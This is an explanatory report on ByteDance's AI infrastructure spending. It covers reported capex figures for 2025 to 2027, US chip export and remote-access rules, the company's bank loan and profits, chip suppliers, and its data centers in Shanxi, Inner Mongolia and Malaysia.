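# ByteDance's AI capital spending and data centers

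## Background: the company, its accounts and its access to chips

ByteDance is a Chinese technology company best known for the short-video apps TikTok, which operates abroad, and Douyin, which operates in China. It also runs the chatbot Doubao, the workplace collaboration tool Lark, and the cloud business Volcano Engine, which sells computing and access to ByteDance's AI models. Press reports put its AI infrastructure budget at about $20 billion for 2025 and as much as $70 billion for 2026, which would make it the largest such spender in China. Nobody outside the company can check these figures directly because ByteDance doesn't publish full accounts. US export law restricts its purchases of the best AI chips, so it rents many of them from companies abroad.

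### What the computing is for

ByteDance's oldest need for computing power comes from its recommendation system, the software that picks the next video. The system scores a pool of candidate videos for each viewer, ranks them, and repeats the process a few swipes later. Each ranking takes very little computing power, but the total is large because an enormous audience swipes all day.

A chatbot needs more computation per request. The model behind Doubao generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model. Generating video takes even more computation, because the model has to process all the frames of a clip, usually many times. ByteDance also needs computing capacity for Volcano Engine's outside customers.

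All of this is inference, the running of finished models. Training a new model requires thousands of top-end chips working together as one machine for weeks or months. *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts the minimum for a trillion-parameter model at several thousand chips, and sometimes tens of thousands.

Tan Dai, Volcano Engine's president, said in June 2026 that use of the Doubao models had passed 180 trillion tokens a day, according to 证券时报's *火山引擎总裁谭待：豆包大模型日均Tokens使用量已突破180万亿*. That is about 2 billion tokens a second. By November Doubao had more than 200 million daily users, and 虎嗅网 describes inference as crowding out training on the chips available in China. These figures don't convert neatly into a number of chips, because producing a token takes far less computation with a small model than with a large one.

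ByteDance also wants more business customers. In September its chief executive, Liang Rubo, promised to put more resources into serving them, after a reorganization that brought Doubao, Lark and Volcano Engine together, according to Yicai Global's *China's ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*. Doubao Work, an office assistant that the company launched on 25 August 2026, passed 8 million daily users within three months. ByteDance put Doubao Work's annual recurring revenue from business customers at more than 2 billion yuan, a little under $300 million, according to 李 (2026), in *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元*. That is so far small compared with a budget in the tens of billions of dollars. Tencent's rival product, WorkBuddy, had more than 10 million daily users and over $500 million in annualized revenue, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI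 Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*.

### Buying chips and renting them

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. Leased computing is data-center space or chips that a company rents, and much of the cost may not appear in the company's capex.

Suppose a company needs $1 billion worth of chips that will last five years. It can buy them, or it can rent the same chips from a landlord who charges $260 million a year, enough to cover the purchase, the landlord's borrowing and a profit. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore electricity.)

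| | Buys the chips | Rents the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Capex in year 1 | $1,000 million | $0 |
| Capex in years 2 to 5 | $0 | $0 |
| Yearly expense | $200 million (depreciation) | $260 million (rent) |
| Cash paid in year 1 | $1,000 million | $260 million |
| Cash paid over five years | $1,000 million | $1,300 million |

The tenant ends up paying more but reports no capex, and the $1 billion chip purchase appears in the landlord's capex. Counting only the tenant's capex therefore misses the chips, while adding the tenant's rent to the landlord's purchase counts them twice. Real accounts are more complicated than the table. Under accounting standards, companies must record many long leases as debts on the balance sheet, and some companies include certain leases in the capex they announce. A headline figure for "AI spending" may therefore include all, some or none of the rent.

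According to 虎嗅网, an overseas subsidiary of ByteDance began leasing 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Glomfjord, a small town in northern Norway, in May 2025, and the order supplied about three quarters of the provider's revenue for the year. *Tiktok-eier utnytter smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge* (Seglsten, 2026), citing the Financial Times, identifies the provider as the data-center company Nscale.

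### What outsiders have to go on

ByteDance is a private company, so it does not have to publish the regular audited reports that Alibaba or Microsoft must file. That leaves five kinds of evidence, none of which can substitute for a set of accounts.

- Insider reports, in which journalists quote people who know the company's plans, can show what managers intended at a given date, but not whether they spent the money or what exactly the figure covers.
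- Loan terms show how much banks will lend ByteDance and at what price, though a borrower can usually spend the money on many things.
- Landlord and government records can tie chips or megawatts to a place, but they rarely give the price the tenant pays, and government totals tend to lump all tenants together. The $95 billion of data-center investment that Malaysia has approved since 2021 is a total of that sort.
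- Analysts' estimates offer the totals that nobody publishes and are only as good as their assumptions. The US think tank IFP, for example, estimated that by the end of 2026 Chinese companies would be able to reach the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips remotely, some 75% of them in Southeast Asia. The estimate does not give ByteDance's share.
- Rivals' published accounts are the most reliable numbers of all, and they show what a given level of spending looks like, but they contain no information about ByteDance.

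### US limits on chips, 2022 to early 2026

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the United States stopped sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues US export rules, gave China's military modernization and surveillance as its reasons. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. On 17 October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) stopped sales of these chips too. 虎嗅网 reports that the price of an A100 in China rose from about 40,000 yuan to nearly 250,000 over 2023, and that quotes for the H800 almost doubled in the week after the October rule.

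By the time of the 2026 rule, sellers needed a license to ship advanced chips to China, and also to supply them to any firm whose ultimate parent had its headquarters there, wherever the chips were going. Sales to a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore therefore required a license too.

ByteDance could still rent computing power abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and it repeated this view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The regulations covered the export of the chips themselves, and the rented chips stayed outside China. Chinese companies therefore trained models in data centers abroad, then ran the finished models for users on chips in China. The Financial Times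 reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers leased from non-Chinese owners.

A Chinese company might also design its own AI chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. When a foundry (a contract chip factory) or a packaging firm handles an advanced logic chip for a designer that BIS has not cleared, the rule treats the chip as a restricted data-center chip unless the firm can show otherwise. In the same week, the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, but the government never enforced it.

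In January 2026 the US loosened its controls, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips below a set performance, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Chips had to have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the US government's measure of computing power, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers being processed. The H200 qualifies with a TPP of about 16,000, while Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, sellers also had to certify that US supply was sufficient, send the chips for independent testing in the United States and guard against remote access by others. The same rule capped volumes at 50% of those sold to US customers.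 ByteDance's suppliers could therefore seek licenses to sell it the H200, which is one generation behind the best chips, though approval was not guaranteed.

Renting abroad remained the way to get the newest chips until the autumn. In early November, according to press reports collected by 虎嗅网, Nvidia's sales staff began telling cloud companies to reserve at least 51% of capacity in new contracts for non-Chinese customers, and Oracle dropped a five-year lease of about 100,000 chips to Tencent, worth about $7 billion, after US officials objected.

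### The remote access rule

Reports give different dates for the rule, from 15 to 19 November 2026. The press release is dated the 15th. BIS filed the text for public inspection on the 16th, and the rule took effect on the 19th, when the Federal Register published it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the renting of computing power indirectly, through licenses for the chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center, "wherever located", that will give a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Johnson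 (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrongly describes this as a restriction on data centers in the embargoed countries, when it depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is based.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s or about 330 B200s. A lease the size of ByteDance's in Glomfjord would be nearly seven times the threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit also applies across "linked data centers", sites networked to share work as one, so splitting an order among several buildings may not avoid it. If a data center begins serving Chinese customers above the threshold after its chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a license at that point.

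Data centers that had such customers before publication got 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that keep serving them without one "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to any data center owner that hopes to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips.

The rule is not formally a ban, because BIS will review license applications case by case. But its stated purpose is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on US chips, so BIS seems unlikely to grant many licenses for such training.

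The license requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies, because BIS sees no comparable security threat in them. The exemption appears to cover the computing behind TikTok's feed, but it does not clearly cover Doubao, video generation or the training of new models. A data center landlord that hosts both kinds of work will have to tell them apart, and the rule requires data centers to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them.

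Other parts of the rule bear on ByteDance less directly:

- Shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now takes a license whoever the customer is, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. That exemption depends on monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in the five countries.
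- Foundries and packagers have fewer ways to overcome the 2025 presumption when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a license, which makes it harder still for a Chinese company to have its own AI chip made abroad.
- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone.

The government argues that using a chip remotely is as good as having it. BIS says the computing power can train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and it calls the control a "logical extension" of the limits on physical sales. The text uses "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order substituted that term for "artificial intelligence". In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the end of a loophole that he said China had exploited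 for years.

China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning US law applied to business between other countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US persists (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Both ministries object to the US claim of authority and to the harm to supply chains, but neither disputes that Chinese companies were using the chips.

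The legal objections are narrower and may matter more to landlords. In the rule, BIS makes a claim about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". The opinions of 2009 and 2014 give landlords a reason to contest it. The process was also unusual. BIS issued the rule without prior notice and comment, taking comments only afterwards, until 19 January 2027. Its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had no precedent in their experience.

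Malaysia's government, which oversees a country where much of the rented computing is located, said on 18 November that data centers there must comply with US rules on AI chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Analysts warned that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth in the country.

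## What insiders and lenders say about the budget

The reported figures for ByteDance's AI budget come from anonymous insiders and, in one case, an outside expert. For 2026, they range from 160 billion to about 470 billion yuan, partly because ByteDance's ambitions grew between reports and partly because some figures describe plans while others describe sums that managers were only discussing.

### The plan for 2025

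On 21 January 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend more than $12 billion on AI infrastructure that year. ByteDance would spend about 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion) on chips in China, double the 2024 amount, and $6.8 billion abroad to train models on Nvidia chips, according to TechNode's *bytedance plans to invest 12 billion on ai chips this year* (2025). A ByteDance spokesperson replied that "the anonymously sourced information about our plan is incorrect", according to Inside Telecom's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Plans to Spend $12 bln on AI Chips*.

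Two days later, Reuters reported a larger figure. Two people briefed on the matter said ByteDance had earmarked over 150 billion yuan ($20.6 billion) for capital expenditure in 2025, much of it for AI. About half would be spent abroad, mainly on data centers and networking equipment, according to The Star's *ByteDance plans US$20bil capex in 2025, mostly on AI, sources say* (2025). ByteDance did not respond to Reuters that day, though ARPU's *ByteDance to Spend $20 Billion on AI in 2025* reports that the company disputed the report.

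Both reports can be roughly right, because Reuters covered the whole company's capex and the Financial Times covered only AI infrastructure. The Financial Times' figure may also include some rent. In December 2024, The Information reported that ByteDance planned to spend up to $7 billion on access to Nvidia chips outside China. If the Financial Times' $6.8 billion is the same money, some of it was probably rent rather than capex.

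Reuters' number has held up better. In December 2025 the Financial Times' own sources put the year's investment at 150 billion yuan.

### The figures for 2026

Those sources also described a preliminary plan to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. Zhang and Xing report in *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* that 85 billion yuan of this would go to AI processors. The total would have been a rise of less than 7%, which seems surprisingly cautious for a company in an AI race. ByteDance probably planned a small increase because it didn't know which chips it could buy. It planned a test order of 20,000 Nvidia H200s at about $20,000 each, or about $400 million in all, and the sources said that capital spending could rise significantly if it could buy more of them freely. The plan excluded billions of dollars in rent for overseas data centers, which is an operating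 expense.

By May, ByteDance intended to spend more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) in 2026, at least 25% above the preliminary figure, two people told the South China Morning Post (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). This is the closest figure to an approved 2026 budget, because the sources described a revised plan in which ByteDance had already allocated a larger share to domestic chips, but neither mentioned a board decision.

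One of the two gave the rising cost of memory chips as a reason for the increase, alongside the company's growing commitment to AI. AI servers need a lot of memory, so they cost more when its price rises. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that memory accounts for 32 billion yuan of a 160 billion yuan budget, and that its price doubles. The same purchases would then cost 192 billion. A budget of 200 billion would leave 8 billion for anything extra, so a 25% increase in spending would buy about 4% more computing. Nobody outside ByteDance knows the real proportions, but the pressure on prices has continued. By December Samsung had sold nearly all its 2027 output of HBM3E, a fast memory that sits beside the processor in top AI chips, according to 东方财富网's *调查｜国产算力 涉过那条河* (2026), a reprint of an investigation by the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald.

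On 27 May, less than three weeks after the South China Morning Post's story, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was discussing capex of as much as $70 billion "this year", more than double the 2025 total (*ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). That is roughly 470 billion yuan, at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The two reports are compatible, because any figure between the Post's "more than" $30 billion and Bloomberg's "as much as" $70 billion fits both. According to Rallies' *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft*, a machine-written news summary, the numbers were preliminary and ByteDance reviewed them every quarter.

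Managers also discussed $100 billion for 2027, if economic and business conditions stayed good. On 19 August, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was still "considering" the $70 billion, and the company's spokesperson did not comment. 凤凰网's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026) is a Chinese version of that story.

The only figure from late in the year is an estimate by an industry expert who follows the buying habits of the big Chinese technology companies. The expert told the Herald, for its 1 December article, that ByteDance's 2026 capex was about 450 billion yuan, or roughly $67 billion. If that is right, ByteDance spent almost as much as Bloomberg's upper figure of $70 billion. But the estimate comes from one unnamed person who gave no method, and Bloomberg's figure had been in the news for six months, so it may have influenced the estimate. It is also unclear whether the 450 billion yuan includes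 rent, which matters a lot because ByteDance leases most of its computing.

| Reported | Original outlet | Covers | Amount | Kind of figure | ByteDance's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Jan 2025 | Financial Times | 2025, AI infrastructure | about 90 billion yuan (over $12 billion) | plan | called it incorrect |
| 23 Jan 2025 | Reuters | 2025, all capex | over 150 billion yuan ($20.6 billion) | plan | no reply that day; disputed, according to ARPU |
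| 23 Dec 2025 | Financial Times | 2026 | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) | preliminary plan | no reply |
| 9 May 2026 | South China Morning Post | 2026 | over 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | revised plan | none reported |
| 27 May 2026 | Bloomberg | 2026 | up to about 470 billion yuan ($70 billion) | under discussion | no comment (August) |
| 27 May 2026 | Bloomberg | 2027 | about 670 billion yuan ($100 billion) | under discussion, if conditions stay good | no comment (August) |
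| 1 Dec 2026 | 21st Century Business Herald | 2026 | about 450 billion yuan ($67 billion) | outside estimate | none reported |

### The $25 billion for 2025, and two errors

Articles about the $70 billion often compare it with $25 billion of actual spending in 2025. The $25 billion figure seems to come from Bloomberg's story of 27 May, though the two sources that suggest this are weak. Rallies gave the figure in its summary that day without naming a source, and Aesop Academy (2026) credited it to Bloomberg four days later.

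A 2025 total of $25 billion is consistent with Bloomberg's description of $70 billion as more than double that year's spending. If "more than double" means less than triple, ByteDance spent between about $23 billion and $35 billion in 2025. The Financial Times' figure of 150 billion yuan ($21 billion or $22 billion) is just below that range, perhaps because it covered only AI infrastructure. The $25 billion figure is therefore plausible, but it is unaudited and no more authoritative than the other insider figures.

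Some reports put the 2026 figure at "$89 billion", which appears to be the same US$70 billion in Singapore dollars. 凤凰网's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026) converts a ByteDance loan of US$29.6 billion into S$37.6 billion, and at that rate US$70 billion is S$89 billion.

The other error is to spread the $70 billion over two years, which halves ByteDance's apparent annual spending. Simonetta's *ByteDance ready to invest USD 70 billion in data centres and AI* says the money will be spent "between 2026 and 2027", but Bloomberg's sources gave the figure for 2026 alone and a separate one for 2027. The English text is a machine translation from Italian, so the mistake may come from the translation.

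### Profits

Bloomberg's sources said that ByteDance would pay for much of the $70 billion from the roughly $50 billion in profit it made in 2025. A month earlier, the Chinese business outlet Yicai had reported that ByteDance's net profit fell by more than 70% in 2025 because of AI spending. 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, calculates that such a fall, from a 2024 profit of about $33 billion, would leave a little over $9 billion.

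Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin, disputed the Yicai report. Li said that the operating margin had slipped slightly in the second half of 2025, far less than Yicai reported, and that revenue and profit had both grown, excluding changes in the cost of preferred shares and options.

That exclusion probably explains most of the gap. Private companies with outside investors often have to record preferred shares as a debt, at their current value. When the company's valuation rises, so does the debt, and the increase counts as a loss although no cash has left the company. Reported net profit can therefore collapse even in a very good year. ByteDance's valuation had reached about $550 billion in a recent share deal, according to Simonetta.

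Later figures support the higher number. ByteDance's net profit for the first half of 2026 was $20 billion, down by a single-digit percentage from a year earlier, according to three people cited in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. It must have earned between $20 billion and $22 billion in the first half of 2025. A full-year profit of $9 billion would then require a loss of more than $10 billion in the second half, which a revaluation of its shares could cause but a small dip in the operating margin could not. The $50 billion and the 70% fall are probably both accurate, with share and option costs excluded from the first and included in the second, though ByteDance has published nothing that would confirm this.

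The $50 billion is the better guide to what ByteDance can afford, because paper losses on shares don't use up cash. Revenue also kept growing, rising about 30% to $120 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the same report, cited in TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026).

### The loan

At the first half's pace, ByteDance would earn about $40 billion in 2026, well short of $70 billion. In June it held preliminary talks with banks about borrowing $20 billion, and in July it launched a syndicated loan, one that many banks share, with an option to increase the amount. Banks offered more than $30 billion, and by 3 September ByteDance had settled on $29.6 billion. The only larger dollar loan in Asia this year was SoftBank's $40 billion bridge loan in March. ByteDance's previous offshore loan, in 2024, was for $10.8 billion.

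The new loan runs for three years, and ByteDance can extend it to five. The opening interest rate is 68 basis points (0.68 percentage points) above SOFR, a US benchmark based on the cost of overnight borrowing, according to Dina (2026), in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*. The rate on the last loan was 85 basis points above SOFR. On $29.6 billion, the new margin comes to about $200 million a year, on top of the benchmark rate. 丁 adds that the rate will change if ByteDance extends the loan, and that it is among the lowest any Chinese technology company has paid on a loan of this kind.

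The banks were still confirming their shares of the loan and nobody had signed it, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). 丁 also described it as unsigned on 6 September. Several headlines had prematurely announced that ByteDance had "raised" or "secured" the money.

The loan's stated purpose is "general corporate purposes". Journalists connect it with data centers because that is where ByteDance's costs are growing, but the terms do not require ByteDance to build any. ByteDance used part of the 2024 loan to refinance $5 billion it had borrowed in 2021, and it may use this loan similarly.

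The loan's price is more informative than its purpose, because banks in a deal this size would normally see accounts that the public cannot. They offered nearly three times as much as in 2024, at a lower margin, which would be odd if those accounts showed that earnings had really fallen by 70%.

A rough sum suggests that ByteDance could afford to spend $70 billion in 2026. Profit would reach $40 billion if it continued at the first-half rate, and the loan, once signed, would add almost $30 billion. ByteDance also agreed in March to sell the games company Moonton to Saudi Arabia's Savvy Games for more than $6 billion. The profit figure already accounts for rent on overseas computing, so that rent doesn't need to be subtracted again. Cash income should be somewhat higher than profit, because depreciation on chips bought in earlier years lowers profit without using cash. Other demands, such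 as debt repayments, would reduce the money available. Spending $100 billion in 2027 would be much harder without another large loan, unless profits jump.

### Who supplies the chips

ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, according to three people who spoke to The Information. It was stockpiling them in case Washington cut off supplies. Two employees said Chinese regulators then barred it from using Nvidia chips in new data centers, which left it with chips it couldn't use. The budget includes the full cost of those chips, but they add no computing capacity, at least until regulators lift the ban.

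The H200 faced a similar obstacle. Feng notes that Washington had approved exports to China, but as of 9 May Beijing had not allowed companies to import the chip. GMT8 Press' *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan* cites a Reuters report that ByteDance would spend about 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026 if H200 sales went ahead. This is more than the 85 billion yuan that the preliminary plan set aside for all AI processors.

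Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, are ByteDance's long-standing domestic suppliers. According to Verdict's account of the disputed Financial Times report of January 2025, Chinese firms including these two were to get about 60% of the chip orders inside China. The rest were to go to Nvidia, for chips it had weakened to comply with US rules. The domestic share of the budget has since grown. Feng says the shift is common among Chinese technology companies, which want to limit their political risk and satisfy Beijing.

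ByteDance also designs its own chips, including chips for inference. Since late 2025, it has used an early version of its own central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs a server. Three people told the South China Morning Post that ByteDance aimed to finish designing the next version by early 2027 and begin mass production in the second half of that year (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*). A CPU handles the work around the model and does not replace an Nvidia chip. That work increases when an AI agent has to call tools and manage many steps.

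The American chipmaker Qualcomm is helping speed up the CPU's development and secure factory capacity for it. Qualcomm has also agreed to supply ByteDance with millions of custom AI chips for its agent software, according to GMT8 Press, citing Bloomberg.

The Herald cites an industry estimate that chips ByteDance designs itself could meet nearly half of its needs by 2027. That seems optimistic, because ByteDance has no chip factory and would have to find a manufacturer willing and able to make the chips.

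### Moving the 2027 budget away from Nvidia

On 2 December 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives in response to the remote access rule. Two people said ByteDance plans to spend more on its own AI chips and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before deciding how much to move. None of the three responded to Reuters.

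The change could make ByteDance's capex a misleading measure in 2027. If it stops paying $5 billion in rent for Nvidia chips in Malaysia and buys $4 billion of Huawei chips for its own data centers in China, its reported capex rises even though it is spending less and quite possibly getting less computing power.

ByteDance may also struggle to buy enough chips. Reuters' sources said that Chinese production cannot keep up with demand. Most Chinese AI chips use 7-nanometer manufacturing, several generations behind the best, and the country's leading foundry, SMIC, has had trouble expanding its output. According to 东方财富网, an analyst told investors that the yield of SMIC's process, or the share of chips that work, is now stable for small chips but not yet for large ones. AI processors are large, and larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. Memory is another limit. ChangXin Memory is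 working on HBM3E in China, but its yields are poorer than those of the market leaders.

Foreign factories can do less to ease the chip shortage than they could before November. Since the new rule tightened the limits on foundries, Taiwan's TSMC has suspended some advanced chip orders from Chinese designers. It has generally steered them toward 28- and 40-nanometer processes, which are far too old for a competitive AI chip. ByteDance's own designs need advanced factory capacity, as do the chips it orders from Huawei and Cambricon, so its plan to rely more on its own designs faces the same shortage.

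Three of Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow. Nearly six months before the rule, ByteDance discussed a budget of $100 billion for 2027, which depended on good business conditions.

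## What is known of the data centers in China and abroad

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, estimates that ByteDance occupies roughly 5 GW of data-center capacity in China and rents nearly all of it. Abroad, the company uses much less power but gets better chips. Information from landlords and governments, along with satellite images, supports parts of this account but rarely shows who owns the chips inside a building.

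### A fifth of China's capacity

In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate that China's data centers have more than 24 GW of capacity and that ByteDance's share is about a fifth. They counted capacity building by building, across more than 1,000 facilities and 60 operators. They assign a building's capacity to its tenant where they can identify one, and for leading operators they also allocate capacity by each operator's customer mix. The 24 GW includes only delivered capacity and excludes about 20 GW with scheduled dates and another 30 GW that has been announced.

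This is the most detailed public estimate of ByteDance's data center capacity, but outsiders can't check the allocations, and published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. The 5 GW also includes the servers that store and stream Douyin's videos, so it doesn't measure AI computing alone, and ByteDance may not yet have filled all the space it has leased.

Landlords' filings give an incomplete picture of ByteDance's data centers. GDS and VNET are the only two Chinese data-center landlords listed in the United States, and Everlyn and colleagues estimate that they won barely a third of the orders ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026. Several other large landlords have never listed on any stock exchange.

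An industry expert gave a lower estimate of the rented share, telling the 21st Century Business Herald that ByteDance leases 60–70% of its computing, according to 东方财富网. SemiAnalysis counts buildings, while the expert seems to be counting chips, and a company can put its own servers in a rented hall. If both figures are right, most of the chips that ByteDance owns are in other companies' buildings.

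The expert's figure of 60–70% is harder to reconcile with the Herald's other estimate, that ByteDance's capex in 2026 was about $67 billion. If that sum bought only 30–40% of the computing ByteDance added this year, landlords would have had to spend at least another $100 billion on the rest, which is hard to believe. More likely, the 60–70% covers all the computing ByteDance now runs, including capacity from earlier years, or the $67 billion includes rent.

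The Herald also reports that ByteDance owns between 100,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips and rents more, thousands or tens of thousands at a time. It rents some from a computing center in Qingyang, in northwestern China, which installed about 30,000 H100s in 2025 and whose largest customers are ByteDance and Alibaba. The Herald does not explain how the center got the chips, which the United States had barred from China since 2022.

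### Shanxi

The best-documented site that ByteDance owns is the Taihang Computing Centre in Datong, in the northern province of Shanxi. Chen's *ByteDance to invest US$614 million in computing centre in China* cites a document on the provincial government's website that approves the second phase. Volcano Cloud (Datong) Technology, which ByteDance controls, operates the project. The plan includes six data-center buildings and 15,604 server cabinets of 12 kW each, for 4.5 billion yuan. If every cabinet drew its full power, the IT load would be about 187 MW.

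DCD's *ByteDance to develop $614m AI data center in Shanxi province, China* lists 12,604 cabinets, which would total 151 MW. DCD took its figures from Chen's newspaper, so the difference between the two reports is probably a typing error. DCD also reports that ByteDance began work in May 2023 on the first phase, which has four buildings.

Baxtel, a trade directory, lists the campus as operational and calls it a primary hub for training language models. The cabinets' power limit makes the training claim doubtful, at least for the largest models. A 12 kW cabinet can power about one server with eight high-end chips. According to the Herald, a Chinese "supernode", a group of chips wired together to work as one machine, draws about 110 kW with 64 chips. The approved design looks better suited to inference and ordinary cloud work, though ByteDance may have changed the halls since the approval.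 A separate Baxtel entry lists another building on the campus as under construction, with 2027 as the planned year.

ByteDance also rents space near Datong from ChinData, and it plans more buildings of its own. In June 2026 it sought contractors to test self-built data centers in mainland China, each with 22 to 60 MW of IT load, according to the news service 华尔街见闻. The notice to contractors did not give the sites' locations.

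### Inner Mongolia

Most of the recent growth is in Ulanqab, a cold, windy city in Inner Mongolia with fiber links to Beijing. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, tracks a VNET campus there. Epoch estimates the IT load from satellite images of the cooling equipment, and assumes that each building starts operating three months after its structure is complete. On that basis, four buildings with a combined IT load of 221 MW were running by December 2025, and nine should provide about 700 MW by late 2027.

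Epoch believes that the campus uses Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and estimates its current computing power at the equivalent of 123,000 H100s. It lists ByteDance as the chips' owner and user, but marks both entries "speculative".

ByteDance's connection with VNET is more certain than its connection with this campus. Cao and Cai (2026), in *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance*, cite people familiar with the deal who said ByteDance placed a record order with VNET for about 500 MW in China to support Doubao and other AI. This is consistent with VNET's first-quarter earnings call, on which the company reported winning 519 MW of orders so far in 2026 (StatementDog, *VNET Group, Inc. (VNET) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Epoch projects growth of 479 MW at Ulanqab, which is close to the size of ByteDance's order, but that may be a coincidence because Cao and Cai's sources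 did not say which sites the order covers.

Tenants can be hard to identify, as at Galaxy, another campus in Ulanqab. *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tour of the campus, where the wind-turbine maker Envision plans 800 MW of IT load and delivered the first 120 MW in August 2026. It describes Galaxy as purpose-built for "two internet giants". ByteDance fits that description, but so do Alibaba and Tencent.

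In September 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance was discussing another 5 to 6 GW in Ulanqab with local providers, according to 凤凰网. That would at least double its total capacity in China. Epoch's cost estimate for the VNET campus works out at about $38 million per megawatt, including chips, so 5 GW would cost around $190 billion at that rate. Even if ByteDance spent $70 billion a year on nothing else, it would take almost three years to cover that cost. The talks must therefore concern many years of building, or capacity that ByteDance may never take.

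On 21 July, ByteDance registered subsidiaries in Ulanqab and Zhongwei, both inland data-center cities, with capital of a little over 200 million yuan (about $30 million) each, according to iNews24's *'데이터센터 확장' 노리는 中 빅테크* (2026). Their registered business includes renting out non-residential property.

### Malaysia

ByteDance has rented data center space in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, since before the AI boom. According to 虎嗅网, Bridge Data Centres opened the first phase of MY06, a Johor site with a planned capacity of 110 MW, in October 2022, with ByteDance as the core tenant. ChatGPT came out a month later, so ByteDance probably took the site for TikTok and general cloud work. It could have moved AI work there since, but nobody has reported which chips are there or who owns them.

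Johor's data centers grew from 10 MW of IT load in 2021 to more than 900 MW by the end of 2025. Two landlords, DayOne and Bridge (now owned by US investors), together hold at least 58% of that capacity. ByteDance is the largest customer of Johor's Chinese-linked operators, according to 虎嗅网.

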